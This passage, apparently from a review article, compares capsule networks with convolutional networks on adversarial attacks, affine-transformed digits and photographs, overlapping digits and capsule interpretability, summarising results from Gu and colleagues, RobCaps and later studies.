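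The paper also tested whether capsules help when images are both transformed and attacked. After random shifts of two pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, the CapsNet classified 69.4% of the unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly and the ResNet 68.1%, a difference within the CapsNet's variation between runs. The vote attack reduced the CapsNet's accuracy on the transformed images to 0.54%. On unattacked AffNIST images, the original 2017 CapsNet still had its 13-point lead over the original ConvNet. Under FGSM, the ConvNet's accuracy fell to 10.18%, while the CapsNet's fell to 15.61% with the standard version of the attack and 10.43% with the vote version.

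Gu and colleagues also found that attacks on the votes evaded reconstruction-based detection more often than standard attacks did, so the detector is not a reliable defence.

Without adversarial training, the CapsNet scored higher than the ResNet-18 under all six attacks in the main comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Gu and his colleagues wrote that it was "too early" to conclude that the CapsNet was more robust, because its transformation matrices gave it extra parameters and because stronger attacks might lower its score further. Mitterreiter and colleagues later cited the paper as showing that capsule networks are as easily fooled as ConvNets. That is a fair description of the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, but the paper did not draw that conclusion about the two kinds of network in general.

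### RobCaps and the claim since 2023

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, made a broader comparison and concluded in favour of capsules. Their main capsule network was DeepCaps, a deeper design from 2019. They compared it with the 2017 CapsNet, with a plain ConvNet of the same depth as DeepCaps, and with ResNet20, a ConvNet that is deeper than DeepCaps but has fewer parameters. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. For the affine tests, they used AffNIST and made similar versions of the other two datasets, with shifts of 10 to 25% of the image size, rotations of up to 20 degrees and zooms of up to 20%.

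| Test | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed MNIST (AffNIST) | 87.60% | 96.39% |
| Transformed GTSRB | 81.14% | 89.75% |
| Transformed CIFAR-10 | 78.66% | 75.84% |
| MNIST under PGD, limit 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB under PGD, limit 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 under PGD, limit 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

Marchisio and colleagues read this as an advantage for capsules that appears as the images become more complex. The CIFAR-10 results fit that reading and the MNIST results are the reverse, but on traffic signs ResNet20 handled transformations better and DeepCaps handled attacks better. (Elsewhere in the paper, DeepCaps scores 84.14% on transformed traffic signs, still below ResNet20.) The plain ConvNet did worse than DeepCaps on all three transformed datasets. Whether capsules appear to help with affine transformations therefore depends heavily on which ConvNet they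 are compared with.

Removing dynamic routing from DeepCaps improved its accuracy on all three transformed datasets by 0.1 to 1.2 points, in line with Gu and Tresp's result. The effect of routing under attack was less clear. Routing made DeepCaps easier to fool with C&W, which succeeded on 86.8% of MNIST images with routing and 74.0% without it. Under PGD, routing helped slightly on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the paper describes accuracy as falling faster under PGD without routing, yet concludes that routing does not help there.

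The attacks in *RobCaps* may have the problem that the vote attack exposed. Marchisio and colleagues cite Gu and Tresp's 2020 paper but not the vote attack, and they calculated all their gradients through the complete network. They also stopped C&W after ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. A test that short partly measures how quickly an attack makes progress, so a network with misleading gradients would do well on it. Marchisio and colleagues tried adversarial training only on DeepCaps, so *RobCaps* doesn't repeat the 2021 comparison in which the CapsNet's lead disappeared. DeepCaps lost more than half its accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation limit was about a sixth of the one Gu and colleagues had used.

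The belief that capsules resist attacks has nevertheless persisted. In her 2025 doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*, Sara Sabour, the first author of the 2017 CapsNet paper, refers to capsules' "inherent robustness to Adversarial attacks". The remark comes in a discussion of the wider impact of FlowCapsules, a network that learns the parts of objects from video, but none of her experiments with that network involves an attack. She supports the remark by citing *RobCaps*, a work on sparsity in capsule networks, and a review of attacks and defences. She does not cite Michels and colleagues or the vote attack.

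Hu and colleagues tested their 2025 network, MSPCaps, only with FGSM and ten steps of BIM on CIFAR-10. The large version kept high accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, while the small version fell below the original CapsNet once the perturbation limit passed 0.01. They included no ConvNet in this test and did not cite the vote attack. Ten steps may also be too few, since BIM did not converge in ten steps in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

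In 2021, Gu and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks or certification could settle the comparison. Certification means proving that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer. An attack can only lower the estimate of a network's robustness, whereas a certificate guarantees a minimum. Neither *RobCaps* nor the MSPCaps paper provides a certificate or tests an attack that bypasses the routing.

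## The 2021 component-by-component comparison with convolutional networks

Gu, Tresp and Han Hu left adversarial attacks out of their 2021 comparison because the race between attacks and defences made firm conclusions difficult. They examined the three advantages claimed for the CapsNet in 2017: recognising shifted and rotated digits, separating overlapping digits, and producing capsules in which each number has a meaning. Most earlier tests had compared a whole CapsNet with a whole ConvNet, so they could not show what caused a difference.

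Gu and his co-authors identified five components that an ordinary ConvNet lacks: a separate transformation matrix for each primary capsule, dynamic routing, the squashing function, the margin loss and class-conditional reconstruction. Instead of margin loss, ConvNets usually train with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. They then ran ablations, removing or swapping one component at a time. For each of the three tests, they also looked for a ConvNet that would beat the CapsNet.

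### Shifted and rotated digits

The ConvNet that lost to the CapsNet in 2017, called ConvNet-FC here, ends in fully connected layers. The first of these has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, which accounts for about 33 million of the network's 35.4 million parameters. What it learns about a stroke in one place does not carry over to the same stroke elsewhere. (The 2017 paper mentions max-pooling in this network. Gu and colleagues list none, but their version scored the same 66% on AffNIST.)

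Their own baseline, ConvNet-Avg, keeps the CapsNet's two convolutional layers and adds global average pooling. The pooling averages each of the 256 feature maps over all positions, and a single fully connected layer turns these averages into ten class scores. The design is common in image classification. The table shows the results under the 2017 protocol, with training stopped at about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits.

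| Network | Parameters (millions) | AffNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-FC | 35.4 | 66 |
| CapsNet | 13.5 | 79 |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 | 81.81 |
| Aff-CapsNet with routing | 7.5 | 89.03 |
| Matrix capsules (2018) | not given | 93.1 |
| Aff-CapsNet | 7.5 | 93.21 |
| ConvNet-Avg | 5.3 | 94.11 |

ConvNet-Avg beat the 2017 CapsNet by 15 points with well under half the parameters. The CapsNet's extra parameters are its matrices (5.9 million) and the decoder that redraws the image during training (2.2 million). The result is closer to a tie against the best capsule networks. Aff-CapsNet was 0.9 points behind, and its accuracy had varied by 0.65 points between runs. The matrix capsules of Hinton's group, which do use routing, were one point behind.

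Aff-CapsNet comes so close because it does nearly the same calculation. It has one matrix $W_j$ for each class and gives every vote the same weight $c$, so the matrix can be moved outside the sum:

$$s_j = \sum_i c\,W_j u_i = c\,W_j \sum_i u_i$$

The network therefore adds up the capsules from all positions before classifying, which is global average pooling apart from a constant factor. Suppose each capsule is a single number, and a digit produces the values 1, 2 and 0 at three positions. With a shared matrix of 3, the votes are 3, 6 and 0, totalling 9. If the digit moves one position to the right, the values become 0, 1 and 2, and the votes still total 9. With separate matrices of 3, 1 and 5, the same move changes the total from 5 to 11.

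The ablations on AffNIST started from Aff-CapsNet.

| Change to Aff-CapsNet | Ordinary digits (%) | AffNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.29 | 93.55 ± 1.47 |
| Add dynamic routing | 99.21 | 90.07 ± 0.98 |
| Use separate matrices | 98.98 | 80.49 ± 0.34 |
| Remove squashing | 97.93 | 80.42 ± 0.39 |
| Reconstruct from all ten capsules | 99.43 | 95.09 ± 0.56 |
| Remove reconstruction | 99.39 | 93.49 ± 0.46 |
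| Use cross-entropy loss | 99.27 | 94.67 ± 0.43 |

Separate matrices lower performance by 13 points, and routing lowers it by 3.5. Squashing appears to matter as much as sharing the matrix, but probably only because of the margin loss, which pushes capsule lengths above 0.9 or below 0.1. Without squashing, the network has trouble reaching those lengths and does not fit its training images completely. ConvNet-Avg does well with neither squashing nor the margin loss.

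Two capsule variants in this table scored higher than ConvNet-Avg's 94.11%. However, Gu and colleagues ran the ablations without early stopping, and the variant with 95.09% also did better than ConvNet-Avg on ordinary digits, so the scores are not directly comparable. It remains unclear which network would score higher if both were fully trained.

Gu and colleagues attributed the CapsNet's original lead over ConvNet-FC to its larger filters, which measure 9 by 9 pixels instead of 5 by 5. After two layers of 9 by 9 filters, each feature covers a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, which is most of a digit, compared with only 5 by 5 pixels after two layers of 3 by 3 filters. The next table gives AffNIST accuracy for different filter sizes.

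| Filter size | CapsNet (%) | ConvNet-FC (%) | ConvNet-Avg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 61.36 | 64.57 | 86.58 |
| 5 × 5 | 70.34 | 66.08 | 90.95 |
| 7 × 7 | 75.82 | about 67 | 92.31 |
| 9 × 9 | 79.12 | – | 94.11 |
| 11 × 11 | 86.79 | – | 90.58 |

Filter size can explain only part of the CapsNet's lead over ConvNet-FC. Larger filters helped the CapsNet much more than ConvNet-FC, but the CapsNet was still ahead by four points with 5 by 5 filters and by about nine with 7 by 7 filters. ConvNet-FC also has two fully connected layers, while the CapsNet has the equivalent of one, which may account for some of the remaining gap. ConvNet-Avg was the most accurate at every filter size. Even with 3 by 3 filters and 0.6 million parameters, it did better than the original CapsNet.

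### Overlapping digits

ConvNet-Avg did much worse than the CapsNet on the overlapping digits of MultiMNIST, because averaging over positions mixes the features of the two digits. Gu and colleagues therefore returned to ConvNet-FC, which preserves position information. They gave it filters as large as the CapsNet's and shrank its fully connected layers to keep the number of parameters similar. This network reached 97.11%, compared with 95.18% for the CapsNet, and it still did better when they varied the amount of training data.

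For the ablations, Gu and colleagues trained the full CapsNet on 6 million images, and it reached 93.26% accuracy. Sharing the matrix, which had raised accuracy by 13 points on AffNIST, lowered it here by almost seven points, to 86.44%. Accuracy fell to 87.24% without squashing, 90.07% without routing, 90.17% without reconstruction and 91.19% with a cross-entropy loss. These drops are all much larger than the spread between runs. They concluded that the CapsNet does well on this task mainly because its separate matrices, and to a lesser extent its routing, let it represent more complicated relationships.

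The result for routing conflicts with their earlier paper. In 2020, Gu and Tresp reported 95.49% accuracy on overlapping digits without routing and 95% with it, and concluded that a network can learn to separate the digits without routing. The 2020 experiment followed the 2017 setup, with 60 million training images, ten times as many as the 2021 ablation. They reported one accuracy for each network, with no measure of spread, and the round 95% may be the 2017 result rather than a new measurement. The 2021 networks had not fully learned their training images, classifying 94.03% of them correctly with routing and 90.28% without. The gap was therefore already present in training, and more data or longer training might have narrowed it.

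The 2021 result is the stronger evidence because it averages five runs of each network under the same conditions. It also agrees with the 2017 paper, where three rounds of routing gave 2.3 points higher accuracy than one. Weights that change with the image should help with overlapping digits, because the same stroke can belong to a 7 in one image and a 1 in another. But routing is not necessary for the task, since the ConvNet with large filters did better without it.

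### The meaning of a capsule's numbers

The third test concerns the 2017 observation that changing one of a capsule's sixteen numbers makes the redrawn digit thicker, wider or more slanted. Gu and Tresp found in 2020 that a network without routing shows the same effect and redraws digits more accurately. For the 2021 paper, Gu and colleagues built three ConvNets, each with a decoder and 160 output numbers, to match the total in the CapsNet's ten digit capsules. ConvNet-R redraws the image from all 160 numbers. ConvNet-CR divides them into ten groups of sixteen and uses only the correct class's group. ConvNet-CR-SF adds the squashing function to ConvNet-CR.

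To compare the networks, they introduced a compactness score, which measures whether a change such as rotation affects a few of the numbers or all of them. They rotated a digit by different amounts, recorded the sixteen numbers for the correct class each time, and calculated the variance of each number. Dividing each variance by their sum gives shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$. The score is the relative entropy (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between these shares and an even split:

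$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k \ln(16\,p_k)$$

If only one number changes with rotation, the score is ln 16, or about 2.77. If two change equally, it is ln 8, or about 2.08, and if all sixteen change equally, it is 0. The final score is an average over the dataset.

| Change to the digit | CapsNet | ConvNet-R | ConvNet-CR | ConvNet-CR-SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0031 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 |
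| Horizontal shift | 0.0107 | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 |
| Vertical shift | 0.0464 | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 |
| Scale | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.0098 | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 |
| Vertical shear | 0.0021 | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 |

ConvNet-CR-SF had the highest score on all six changes. Gu and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a CapsNet without routing, so this result is evidence against routing, not against capsules. ConvNet-CR, which has no squashing, scored lower than the CapsNet on four of the six changes.

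All the scores are also very low, so no network in the table came close to having one number for each property. The highest score, 0.32, is about an eighth of the maximum, and the CapsNet's 0.0031 for rotation means that its sixteen numbers respond almost equally. These scores are compatible with the redrawn digits, because changing one number may rotate the digit slightly even if a real rotation changes all sixteen.

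### Whether the results support the title

The paper's title, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, is broader than its results. A different network performed best on each test: ConvNet-Avg on AffNIST, ConvNet-FC with large filters on overlapping digits, and the CapsNet without routing on compactness. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that there is "no single ConvNet that can outperform CapsNet in all cases".

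The experiments show that neither of the first two abilities requires capsules, since an ordinary ConvNet of similar or smaller size did better on each. This is enough to reject the 2017 evidence for a general advantage. A supporter of capsules could reply that one CapsNet design did reasonably well on everything, while the ConvNet had to be redesigned for each test. For example, ConvNet-Avg is robust because it discards positions, which is also why it fails on overlapping digits.

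The main experiments used only MNIST digits, and the ablations covered only the 2017 CapsNet and its variants. In the conclusion, Gu and colleagues limited their claim to CapsNets with dynamic routing and left other datasets and other capsule designs to future work.

### How later researchers took up the question

Mitterreiter and colleagues summarised the paper more cautiously than its title does. They wrote that the parts of a CapsNet have contradictory effects on different tasks, and that CapsNets are not generally superior when compared with the right baseline. They also tested the theory behind the claim. If a capsule's length represents the probability that something is present, rotating or shifting the image should not change that length. In their experiments, the lengths before and after a transformation matched less closely as the transformation grew stronger, both in deep networks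 and in the original 2017 design.

In his 2022 dissertation, Gu repeated this conclusion as part of a wider comparison of how many assumptions about images a network should have built in. He regarded capsule networks as having more of these assumptions than ConvNets, and vision transformers as having fewer. The extra assumptions did not make capsule networks more robust. Vision transformers had mixed results, which he attributed to their attention mechanism, which weights the patches of an image. It can largely ignore a patch with natural noise, but an attacker can design a patch that the mechanism weights heavily.

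A 2026 study of pooling by Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, raises a question about why ConvNet-Avg did so well. They kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older 16-layer ConvNet, and replaced its fully connected layers with global average pooling and one small output layer. On photographs from 160 ImageNet classes, this change reduced the average loss of accuracy from shifting the images from 9 to 6 points. It did not improve robustness to rotations of up to 20 degrees or to changes of scale, and the original network was slightly more robust to both.

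AffNIST combines shifts with rotation, scaling and shear, and Gu and colleagues did not report separate scores for each. The training digits already appeared at random positions, so better handling of shifts alone is unlikely to explain ConvNet-Avg's 28-point lead over ConvNet-FC. Pooling probably helped with the other changes too, at least for digits. Rotating a small digit by 20 degrees moves most of its strokes by only a few pixels, and pooling may reduce the effect of such small movements. The 2026 results suggest this benefit may not extend to photographs, although they come from a network whose convolutional layers were not retrained for pooling.

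Other researchers have since reported advantages for different capsule designs. In *RobustCaps* (2022), Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma trained and tested networks on images rotated by any angle and shifted by up to two pixels. Their capsule network uses convolutions that apply each filter in four orientations, followed by capsule layers that compute routing weights in one pass. The table shows accuracy on the most strongly transformed test images. The group-equivariant ResNet is a ConvNet with similar rotated filters.

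| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (2017) | 59.90 | – |
| ResNet-34 | 81.65 | 52.11 |
| Group-equivariant ResNet-34 | 89.10 | 65.92 |
| RobustCaps | 91.36 | 67.18 |

The baselines are strong, since ResNets normally end in global average pooling. RobustCaps beat them, so a capsule network can do better than a good ConvNet on transformed photographs. But most of the improvement over the plain ResNet came from the rotated filters, which a ConvNet can use too. The remaining lead was one to two points, with no spread given. The networks were also trained on every kind of rotation, whereas Gu's AffNIST test measures performance on changes that were not in the training data. The original CapsNet was far behind the ResNets, as Gu's results would suggest, although the ResNets also trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images.

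Researchers at the University of Aberdeen have tested whether capsules can capture an object's pose. In *Capsule Network Projectors Are Equivariant and Invariant Learners*, Everett, Durrant and colleagues (2024) trained capsule networks and a ResNet-18 on computer-generated images of three-dimensional objects. The capsule networks explained 80 to 84% of the variation in how far an object had rotated, compared with 76% for the ResNet. They were much worse at classifying the object, with 60 to 74% accuracy against 87%. The group's 2025 network, EquiCaps, shows a similar trade-off. Konstantinou and colleagues report that it led on rotation but had a classification accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 87.4% for the best method without capsules.

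These results are compatible with Gu's because they measure a different ability. A robust classifier gives the same answer however the object is turned, while a pose predictor has to give a different answer for each position. EquiCaps also uses its capsules only during the first stage of training. For the final predictions, Konstantinou and colleagues removed the capsule layers and used the output of the underlying ResNet-18 after global average pooling. Training with capsules had led this ordinary ConvNet to preserve information about pose, which was still present after pooling.
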